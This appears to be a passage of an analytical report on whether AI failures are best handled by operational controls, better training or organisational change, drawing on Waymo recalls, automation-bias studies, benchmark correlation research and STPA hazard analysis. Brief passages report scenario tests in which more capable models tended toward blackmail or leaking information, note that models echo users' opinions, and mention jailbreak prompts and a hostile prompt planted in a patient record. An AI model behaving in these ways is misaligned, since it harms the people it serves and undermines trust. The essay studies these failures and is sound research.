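The 2026 recalls show more directly what controls can do while the cause of a failure remains. In May, Waymo recalled its fleet over a flaw that could send cars into flooded roads. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

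On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall listed eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent remedy.

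Supporters of managing failures can reasonably count this as a success. The company and the regulator removed the dangerous condition before anyone was hurt, without first working out what was wrong with the software. But similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Whatever Waymo changed after the first halt did not stop the failure from recurring once the cars returned. The department will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, so even the regulator treats the restriction as a way to allow time for a repair.

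Repairs can also fail. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights and recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), but cars kept passing buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began examining whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

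A restriction would be harder to apply here because a school bus may stop on almost any residential street, whereas freeways are marked on a map and a company can keep its cars off them. Waymo could withdraw its cars during the school run, but riders would lose service and the company would lose some business. The more widely a hazard is spread across the conditions in which people want to use a system, the more of that use they have to give up to avoid it.

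### Whether an assistant is enough like a car

Waymo's method depended on conditions that the company could limit, harms that people could count, and human drivers to compare with. A general-purpose assistant has none of these to the same degree. Its users can ask about anything, and its developer cannot list all the situations in which they will rely on the answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about safety cases, which in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. The paper proposes templates that developers would update as the system changes. These could make the safety argument easier to inspect, but they can't supply evidence about uses that nobody foresaw.

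Counting harms is also harder. An airbag deployment is strong evidence of a crash, whereas an invented allergy may go unnoticed in a patient's record for years. Fox and colleagues found that the error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions, a problem that doesn't really arise when counting airbag deployments. For many uses of a chatbot, such as advice that a person would otherwise have sought from a friend or not at all, the human baseline is unclear.

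The hospital's record-summarising assistant falls somewhere in between. The hospital can restrict it to one task, ask doctors to write summaries of the same records, and have reviewers count the errors in both sets without knowing which is which. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find none that do. The assistant produces that many in a month, but checking them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The hospital might have to repeat much of this work when the vendor changed the model.

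The method therefore extends to language models mainly where deployers give up some of the models' generality. A hospital that wants only summaries may find this limit acceptable, but it is much less acceptable to a company whose product is a general-purpose assistant.

### When the check is a person

Waymo's record also comes from a system with no driver supervising it. IIHS notes that partially automated cars, which always need an alert human driver, carry different risks because supervision is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. Most hospitals that use AI to write notes rely on the same kind of human supervision. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green raised the general objection in the title of his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. If people cannot do the checking a policy assigns them, the policy may provide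 reassurance but little protection.

Several experiments support this worry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

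But laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. That is encouraging for hospitals, but thirteen is a small number of studies, and the junior doctors at NYU Langone showed signs of the bias while doing familiar work.

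The design of the check probably matters as much as who does it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, but a clinician would have to read the whole record first. Showing the relevant line of the record beside each dose would be more practical, since the clinician could compare the two in seconds.

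This design can fail when the summary leaves out a drug, because the clinician then has no dose on the screen to compare with the record. People overlook what an automated aid fails to flag (errors of omission) as well as follow its bad advice (errors of commission). A separate program that listed every current prescription would catch the missing drug even if the clinician and the model both overlooked it.

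The hospital can also measure how many errors its clinicians catch. It could mix practice summaries containing known errors with real summaries, count how many of those errors the clinicians catch, and remove the practice summaries before anything enters a patient's file. If the hospital's safety case assumed that clinicians catch nine errors in ten and they caught only five in the test, it would know to add another control or stop using the assistant for doses without waiting for a patient to be injured.

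## The case that failures come with the method, and the case that better training removes them

A hospital can plant errors in practice summaries to learn how often its clinicians miss an invented dose, but this does not stop the AI assistant from inventing doses. Many AI researchers would rather work on the model. Some think the failures come with learning from data, so organisations should keep such models out of dangerous work or build them differently. Others think the failures diminish as developers improve models, data and training objectives, so they see research as the remedy and frameworks as mostly paperwork.

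### No guarantee outside the data

Training does not guarantee that the patterns a model learns will hold for unfamiliar inputs, and its wrong answers to those inputs may be as fluent as its correct answers to others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, has long considered this a permanent defect. In an essay on what might follow generative AI, he wrote that the technology's reliability failings "can never be solved, given their inherent nature".

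Marcus's criticism has not softened much. In September 2026, he shared a reporter's post about an AI-assisted intelligence report that sent the US military to intercept a Chinese ship (Marcus, *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, 2026). The report's claim that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme was reportedly a hallucination. Later that month, he argued in a PBS News interview that companies cannot be left to police themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

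Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that generative AI should be kept out of weapons and any other system that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. She ranks tasks by the reasoning they require. Keeping a drone level takes skill, and keeping it inside a permitted area takes rules. Handling a situation that no rule fits takes knowledge, and acting when most of the facts are missing takes expert judgement. Conventional automation already handles skill-based and rule-based tasks well. Companies want generative AI for the harder tasks, but because it makes things up, it adds to the uncertainty it was supposed to resolve.

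She would lift the ban once developers can predict when hallucinations are likely, even though she thinks nobody can eradicate them. If shadows in tunnels caused a car to detect objects that weren't there, for example, brighter headlights might help. Until then, the ban would cover the hospital's assistant, because she counts medical transcription as a high-risk use.

Some of Cummings's evidence is weaker than her argument. She reports that driverless cars have had about twice as many crashes from braking for non-existent objects as from missing real ones. But that ratio doesn't show the number of crashes per mile, the measure on which Waymo's cars do far better than human drivers. Cummings would answer that people supervise these cars remotely, so the record reflects the staff's work as well as the cars'. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues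 that slow adoption causes deaths, potentially tens of thousands a year. Cummings's figures on language models come largely from GPT-4, which succeeded in roughly 12% of planning attempts in one study, so they are weak evidence about what a hospital could buy now. She has not changed her mind, however, and Chicago's Morning Answer's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies* (2026) reports her saying that the technology doesn't do what companies claim.

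New Lines Institute (2026) judges machine learning by the standard for safety-critical systems and argues that better benchmark scores do not meet it, because they provide no guarantees, are unstable, and transfer poorly to real use. Risk management frameworks are open to the same objection because they ask organisations to reduce risk to an acceptable level. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that Cold War risk analyses established accepted thresholds for nuclear systems, whereas governments have agreed on none for AI. Without a threshold, an organisation can claim to manage the risks of a use that a nuclear regulator would refuse.

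### Products that never worked

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues start from the complaint that many deployed systems do not work at all. They took 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 from a database that journalists helped to compile, examined them and sorted them into four groups.

Some products attempt impossible tasks. No data could let a program read criminality from a face, because there is no plausible connection between the two. Predicting where crime will happen is impossible in practice, because police records cover only the crimes that people reported or officers found.

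Engineering failures come from the developer's choices. A testing company's voice-recognition system flagged 97% of 58,459 English-language tests taken in the UK as suspicious, and the government began cancelling visas. Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on records so faulty that the state first had to discard two-thirds of them. Raji and colleagues also count missing safety features as engineering failures, such as the lack of a failsafe on a smoke alarm that people could accidentally switch off with a wave of the hand.

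Other failures appear only after deployment. When asked what to do during a seizure, a search engine answered with a list of things not to do. Attackers have fooled facial recognition with printed masks. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year.

The last group is communication failures. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants largely did by hand. Amazon promoted its facial recognition service with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then said after criticism that police should use 95% or 99%.

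Raji and colleagues argue that policymakers, and even critics of AI, assume the products work. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, usually check whether it selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether it predicts anything about job performance. If it doesn't, equalising the selection rates makes hiring fair only in the way a lottery is, while the employer believes the software is assessing candidates. This criticism fits the guidance of 2022 better than today's. In its 2023 framework, NIST tells organisations to ask whether a system achieves its purpose, and Raji and colleagues themselves acknowledged that US medical-device guidance and the draft EU AI Act addressed performance to some extent.

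Their taxonomy does little to support the claim that failures come with the method. The only failures that can't be fixed are those on impossible tasks, where the task itself is at fault. A competent team could have prevented many of the others. The cases also can't be used to estimate how common failure is, because the researchers selected them for having failed.

A familiar excuse for failures is that nobody can guarantee bug-free code, which also makes it hard for courts to say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues reply that most of the failures they describe are not corner cases, and that a product without basic functionality should never have gone on sale. US consumer-protection law already covers misleading claims, even without proof of intent, and buyers can write performance requirements into their contracts.

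### Refusing the use, adding rules or proving the result

People who think the method is at fault propose three remedies. The simplest is to ban AI from particular uses. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to bar generative AI from that work because even minute errors could compromise safety thresholds. Cummings acknowledges that developers discover many failures only in real use, so a banned system may never mature. She proposes the other two remedies: physical test ranges, where systems could meet realistic conditions without endangering the public, and a national research programme on hallucination.

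A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a neural network with explicit rules or symbols. The hospital would have a small one if its model wrote the narrative and ordinary software copied in the doses. An interview in Communications of the ACM gives a larger example, AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a Nobel Prize. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus thinks the big AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, such as in the programming tool Claude Code, while publicly insisting that scale is enough.

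Scientific American quotes two prominent opponents of this hybrid approach. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "incompatible" with how these networks learn. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Part of the disagreement is over what "symbolic" means. If it covers every program that a model can call, nearly all AI agents are already hybrids, and Marcus is right only in a weak sense. Rules also prevent only the errors they cover, so the software may copy a dose correctly while the model wrongly writes that the patient has stopped taking the drug.

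A formal guarantee is stronger. The developer writes a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, states exactly what must never happen, and has a computer check a proof that it cannot. For the hospital, the developer might state that every dose in a summary must equal the dose in the prescribing system. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent statement for "leaves out nothing the next doctor will need". The proof also depends on the description being accurate. If a doctor typed the wrong dose into the prescribing system, the software can meet the guarantee and still copy the wrong dose into the summary.

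### How far training has already gone

Predictions of lasting limits on AI have held up poorly. Cummings's 2025 paper lists mathematics among the tasks generative AI cannot reliably do on its own. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that a dinner companion had asked him the night before whether such a proof was still several years away. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" in 2022, but by September 2026 PBS News was describing growing concern about losing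 control of it.

Today's models still learn statistical patterns from data, as GPT-4 did. Optimists reasonably infer that older models were held back by their size, training data or objectives, all of which developers can change, rather than by a limit of learning from data. A fix to the model itself also reaches every customer at once, whereas each hospital has to pay for its own checks.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but doubts that it will carry over. Alpöge guided the work for months. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it relied on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Medicine has nothing comparable. Lean would have rejected any invalid step in the final proof, however many Claude produced along the way, so people can trust the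 proof without trusting the model. An AI scribe also has to get each note right the first time, while a mathematician needs only one success after any number of failed attempts.

Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree less here than they seem to. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", and Marcus says that checkable domains have gained most. They disagree about how much of the world is checkable. A developer can automatically compare a dose with the record and reward the model for getting it right. It is much harder to score whether a summary omits something that will matter next month, so invented doses may well become rare before harmful omissions do.

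### Which safety measures rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models also score higher on safety tests, using 26 chat models. To measure capability, the researchers took each model's scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This capability score captured about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed order. The researchers regarded anything below 0.4 as low.

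| Class of failure | What the test measures (higher is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Brittleness | Handling questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| Bias | Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Bias | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Safety failure | Resisting human-written prompts that try to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
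| Safety failure | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Safety failure | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The optimists were right about the first two rows, at least for those tests. Bias was barely correlated with capability, and some safety problems got worse as capability increased. Training may still help with a problem that has a low correlation, but it has to target that problem deliberately, because general improvement did not fix it. Ren and colleagues therefore advised safety researchers to leave alone the problems that scale will solve and concentrate on those that persist.

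A gain in capability can be presented as a gain in safety through the choice of formula alone. One example is the measurement of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the sum of two terms. If a model states confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, the terms are (*a* − *c*)², the calibration error, and *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. An assistant that always claims 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another that always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score across language models, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration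 error alone. A hospital that wants its assistant to abstain when unsure needs the measure of calibration error.

Later results are less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety tests for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 models tested. Models' scores on that measure correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models the researchers tried. With samples this small, a few extra models can reverse a conclusion, and Ren and colleagues had only 26.

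Other findings still suggest that greater capability does not by itself make models behave better. In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to behave worse. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and a low tendency towards dangerous behaviour. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, but safety tests with the same label did not. According to the paper, this need not mean the tests are bad, since a concept such as safety may have many dimensions. A vendor's single "safety score" is therefore poor evidence that any particular failure has become rarer.

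### How to read an impossibility theorem

Critics of the method sometimes appeal to impossibility proofs, because a proof would settle a question that trends in test scores cannot. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey dozens of these results in *Impossibility Results in AI* and find that some are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. For example, one theorem about the uncontrollability of AI holds under what they call "degenerate conditions".

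According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem is given equal weight. Suppose a model must predict whether each of two new patients has a disease, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely whatever the earlier data showed. Any method then gets one patient right on average, so training doesn't help. But diseases follow patterns that make some combinations more likely than others, so the theorems, though true, reveal almost nothing about how well a method will work in a hospital.

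Similarly, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some specified thing. An engineer can still prove that a particular short program copies doses correctly.

It also matters whether a result concerns the worst case or the average. The proof NIST reported in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, is about the worst case. Some prompt will get through, but the theorem as stated doesn't establish how often ordinary users will come across one. The worst case is very important for a public chatbot, because attackers look for it. It is less important for a summarising tool that only hospital staff can use, although an attacker could still plant a hostile prompt in a patient's record.

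Some limits come from missing information. Two patients may have identical records but need different doses because of a difference in kidney function that nobody has tested for. No model of any size can get both doses right from the records alone. More training won't change that, but a blood test would supply the missing information. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this kind of limit indistinguishability, and it resembles the practically impossible tasks that Raji and colleagues describe.

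The model could also decline to give a dose, an option that many impossibility results leave out. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. So any proof that all language models must hallucinate has to exclude that model, perhaps by requiring an answer to every question or by counting a refusal as an error. Abstention also gets around Rice's theorem, since a checking program that may reply "cannot tell" need never be wrong.

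A model that declines to answer too often is safe but useless, and if it declines the wrong questions it is unsafe as well. How well abstention works therefore depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Abstention also doesn't help where delay causes the harm, as when a triage tool passes an urgent case to a nurse who cannot see the patient for an hour.

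## The case that the causes lie in organisations and society

A triage tool that passes uncertain cases to a nurse is safe only if the clinic has enough nurses. If a patient waits an hour because one nurse covers two wards, retraining the model will not shorten the wait. Two groups of researchers think engineers who study only the model miss causes like this one, but the groups would change different things. Structural critics, many of them legal scholars and sociologists, look at what AI is used for and who decides. System-safety engineers, whose methods come from industries such as aviation, look for weak control over everything around the model, including staff, managers and regulators.

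### Repair as the default

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that lawmakers who treat the harms of AI as risks import habits from older fields such as environmental law. One habit is to take the use of a technology for granted and try to fix its problems. She calls this "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. For software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, a risk regulator would ask how accurate the predictions are and whether the errors fall evenly. Risk regulation tends to skip the political question of whether a judge should sentence one person according to statistics about others.

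Risk regulation also favours harms that people can count. The formal calculation includes only these, so other harms may be left out altogether. An injury to someone's dignity, for example, is harder to count than a wrong dose. Adding up harms across a population also hides who bears them. Suppose software saves 100,000 benefit claimants ten minutes each but wrongly cuts off the income of 50 people. The total of more than 16,000 hours saved may make the software look worthwhile in a table of costs and benefits, even though those 50 people bear all the harm.

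Kaminski also warns that experts can end up making policy decisions that are presented as technical work, as in the private bodies that write the AI Act's standards. Risk regulation also seldom compensates people when prevention fails. Lawsuits can compensate them, and their outcomes give regulators information about what went wrong.

Regulators still seldom consider refusing a use of AI, although the AI Act bans a few practices and NIST asks organisations to consider non-AI alternatives. NIST's second draft in places made ending a project sound drastic. In its comments on the draft, the civil-rights group ACLU (2022) wanted NIST to treat ending a project as routine, since a system may cost too much or do no better than a simple formula. An agency might spend millions building software to detect benefit fraud, then more on audits and on repaying people whose benefits it wrongly stopped, when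 paying a few more claims could be cheaper. The ACLU also asked that organisations publish, in advance, the conditions under which they would withdraw a system.

The ACLU also doubted that companies would use a voluntary framework to decide against a profitable product. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* offers some support. In it, 62% of an expert panel disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, and one member, the UN official Tshilidzi Marwala, said that the incentives favour profit over addressing risks. But these are opinions, and the panel mainly attributed this to the speed of the technology, the vagueness of the risks and the limits of regulation.

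### Fairness outside the model

Computer scientists usually describe a program by its inputs and outputs. Leaving out the rest, which they call abstraction, lets them reuse the program in many settings. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or an employer and not of the software they use. A designer who leaves the court out of the description makes what they call an abstraction error, and cannot tell whether defendants get fair treatment.

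The main example is the risk score that some US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A score might pass a test of equal treatment because it recommends detaining 20 of every 100 white defendants and 20 of every 100 Black defendants. If judges follow every recommendation, except that they also detain 10 of every 100 Black defendants whom the score recommended releasing, they detain 20% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Testing the software alone would not reveal this gap.

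The same error takes other forms. A developer may move a score to a second court where judges behave differently, so that a guarantee from the first court no longer holds. Writing fairness as a formula leaves out procedure, which matters in law. An employer who dismisses someone because of race acts illegally, even if dismissing the same person for another reason would have been lawful. A score can also change what judges aim for. If it measures only how dangerous people are, judges may give less weight to rehabilitation. Finally, a designer who starts from the software can skip the question of whether the court needs software at all.

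EU policy documents on AI have relied heavily on debiasing, which means adjusting the data, the model or its outputs until some statistic is equal across groups. In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses (2021) examined several of these documents and found the approach too narrow. A recruitment platform might send an online test to equal percentages of disabled and non-disabled applicants and consider itself fair, although blind applicants cannot complete the test. A university might admit men and women at the same rate while picking the best-qualified men and passing over some of the best-qualified women. Debiasing also does not address whatever kept some groups from applying.

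Balayn and Gürses also object that debiasing lets the company selling a system decide what counts as discrimination. They would keep debiasing for the narrow uses it suits, and give affected people the power to trigger independent audits and contest harmful services. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, the digital-rights network's summary of the study it commissioned, urges policymakers to tackle the "root causes of the power imbalances" that AI brings, which are quite different from a flaw in a training target.

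The final AI Act has not ended this dispute. Deman (2026) argues that the Act treats bias as a technical matter of product safety and is ill-suited to preventing discrimination, which is a legal and normative concept. Whether a system discriminates is still decided under the EU's existing equality law. Deman also finds a gap in the Act on emergent bias, which arises once a system is in use. For example, police might patrol an area more because software flagged it, make more arrests there, and feed those arrests back into the data.

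These examples show that a fair model does not guarantee fair treatment, but not how often institutions make a model's effects worse. Sometimes institutions make them better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answering a child-welfare hotline saw a risk score for each family. The ACLU cites research finding that the staff reduced some of the racial disparities that would have resulted from following the score.

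### Accidents with no single cause

System safety deals with accidents. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a made-up dose, normal for most adults but too high for one frail patient. The pharmacy software blocks only doses that would endanger every patient, so it lets this one through. The clinician who should compare the summary with the record has forty more to finish before the shift ends, and the nurse who gives the drug has learned to trust the summaries. If any one of these had been different, the patient might not have been harmed.

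Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail* that disasters usually happen when several faults combine, each too small to cause the accident alone. He thought people who single out one fault as the root cause are mostly satisfying a need to blame something. He also thought that complex systems always contain faults, which workers compensate for every day, so the faults that will combine to cause the next accident are probably already there.

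*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's model of accidents to AI. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of the whole set of controls, from the software and its users up to managers and regulators. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. High reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In the hospital example, the pharmacy software did what its makers designed it to do.

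Leveson distrusts safety estimates based only on probabilities. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two checks only after deciding what counts as a failure, and they cannot assign a rate to an interaction they did not foresee.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's performance, traces the causes further up the organisation. It finds that before many famous disasters, somebody inside already knew of the danger. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors began the run that brought it down. The bank failed even though its risk management process had detected the problem.

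Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in AI companies, such as safety reviewers who cannot veto a release and managers who treat benchmark scores as proof of safety. They also cite a US health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs although its developers had worried about bias, which suggests that good intentions may not be enough. But they chose their cases because the outcomes were bad, so the cases do not show how much more often hurried or profit-driven organisations have accidents than others do.

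After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's role as the probable cause, but it also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. The term might also apply to a clinician who signs off forty AI summaries in a shift.

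### A hazard analysis of fraud scores

Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines the controls around a model as well as the model itself. Dobbe illustrates the ideas behind it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. An analyst applying STPA before the system went live might have proceeded roughly as follows.

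The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, including an innocent family losing its home, and then identifies the hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the authority is reclaiming money from a family without having established any fraud. If the family has no savings, it could lose its home. A wrong score alone is not a hazard, because an official may check it and drop the case.

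Each hazard leads to a constraint. Here, the authority must not reclaim money until an official has confirmed the fraud from evidence other than the score and the family has had a chance to reply. If officials follow this rule, it protects families even when the model is wrong.

The analyst then maps who controls whom. Ministers set goals for the authority, managers set targets for caseworkers, and caseworkers use the scores to decide what happens to families. Information should travel back up through appeals, complaints and counts of overturned decisions. According to Dobbe, any person or system exercising control needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate picture of the process. The Dutch system had a way to act, but it used illegitimate data and lacked safeguards, and its designers did not account for how an accusation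 affects a household.

After drawing the map, the analyst looks for actions that would break the constraint. Leveson groups these into wrong actions, missing actions, actions at the wrong time, and actions that stop too soon or go on too long. An official might demand repayment from an innocent family, fail to suspend collection during an appeal, demand the money before hearing the family's side, or keep deducting it after clearing them. The analyst then asks why a reasonable official might do each of these. Perhaps the screen shows a score without any evidence, or managers judge caseworkers by the number of cases they close.

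The authority could address these causes by showing officials the evidence, changing the target, and having the payment software block collection while an appeal is open. Retraining the model might reduce the number of innocent families flagged, but it would not stop deductions from continuing after an official had cleared someone.

The authority keeps monitoring after launch, because organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards higher risk. Warning signs might include officials accepting nearly every flag or a growing backlog of appeals.

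This example benefits from hindsight. An analyst working beforehand might never have thought that a fraud score could lead to someone losing their home, so Dobbe wants the people at risk to take part in the analysis. General-purpose models are harder to analyse. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and colleagues produced a hazard analysis framework for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code, and covered social and economic hazards as well as technical ones. But the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess how thousands of customers will organise their staff and appeals, whereas a benefits authority can map its own.

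### Better control or a different purpose

A structural critic could accept every step of the Dutch analysis and still object to the system. The analysis is about how to look for fraud without ruining innocent families, and it is based on the assumption that the state should use software to look for fraud among people who claim benefits. The ACLU similarly notes that many US police departments bought software to predict violent crime and petty theft but not white-collar crime. Better control of that software would not change whom the police had chosen to watch.

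A system-safety engineer could fairly reply that giving benefit claimants a vote on the fraud system would not ensure that anyone noticed a six-month backlog of appeals. Someone would still have to design the feedback process and act on what it revealed, no matter who held power.

The two approaches overlap in the list of losses. If a ministry draws up that list alone, it may put payments to fraudsters at the top, and STPA will then help it build an efficient system for catching people. Dobbe has connections to both groups. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety, and his wider research covers democracy and justice. He accepts that any method like STPA reinforces some people's power over others, and says analysts should be open about this. He also thinks the method can help people decide when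 not to use AI at all.

### Impact assessments, audits and excuses

Defenders of risk management frameworks can reply that the documents already cover much of this. Even the draft that the ACLU criticised called for consulting affected communities. The Council of Europe has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, among others, to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them.

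Kaminski points out that "impact assessment" can mean quite different things. Under US environmental law, agencies publish one so that people can debate a project before it starts. Under EU data protection law, a company writes one mainly so that a regulator can hold it to account, and need not publish it. In NIST's approach, it is an internal management tool. A hospital could complete an assessment of this last kind, consult its patients, and then ignore them, which is why the ACLU wanted affected communities to help make the decisions. But Kaminski notes that consultation can overburden the people most exposed to harm, and a patients' group would need time and expert help to review everything a hospital buys.

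Structural demands are also hard to audit. It is unclear, for instance, how an auditor would test whether a hospital has given its patients more power. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can design for every social contingency, and suggest that designers evaluating a system include at least one social element, such as how a judge responds to its score. Culture is even harder to check. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the others regarded the dissent as a formality. If a framework required every developer to appoint a sceptic, many would probably appoint one and carry on as before.

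However, some of the proposals would be easy to check. An auditor could confirm that an organisation has published its conditions for withdrawing a system, recorded the alternatives it considered, and given its safety reviewers a veto. Kaminski herself would keep risk regulation, partly because the other legal tools also fit AI poorly, and would add individual rights and liability.

Another worry is that attributing an injury to many causes gives developers an excuse to blame the other causes and leave the model as it is. Some failures do come from a definite fault. Kroll and colleagues mention two bugs in Intel processors that complete testing would have revealed. Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path, and the driver died. The NTSB found that the design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for too long, but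 also that the car could not identify the crossing lorry. Dobbe concludes that the maker should either redesign the vision system or restrict it to situations where its errors are harmless.

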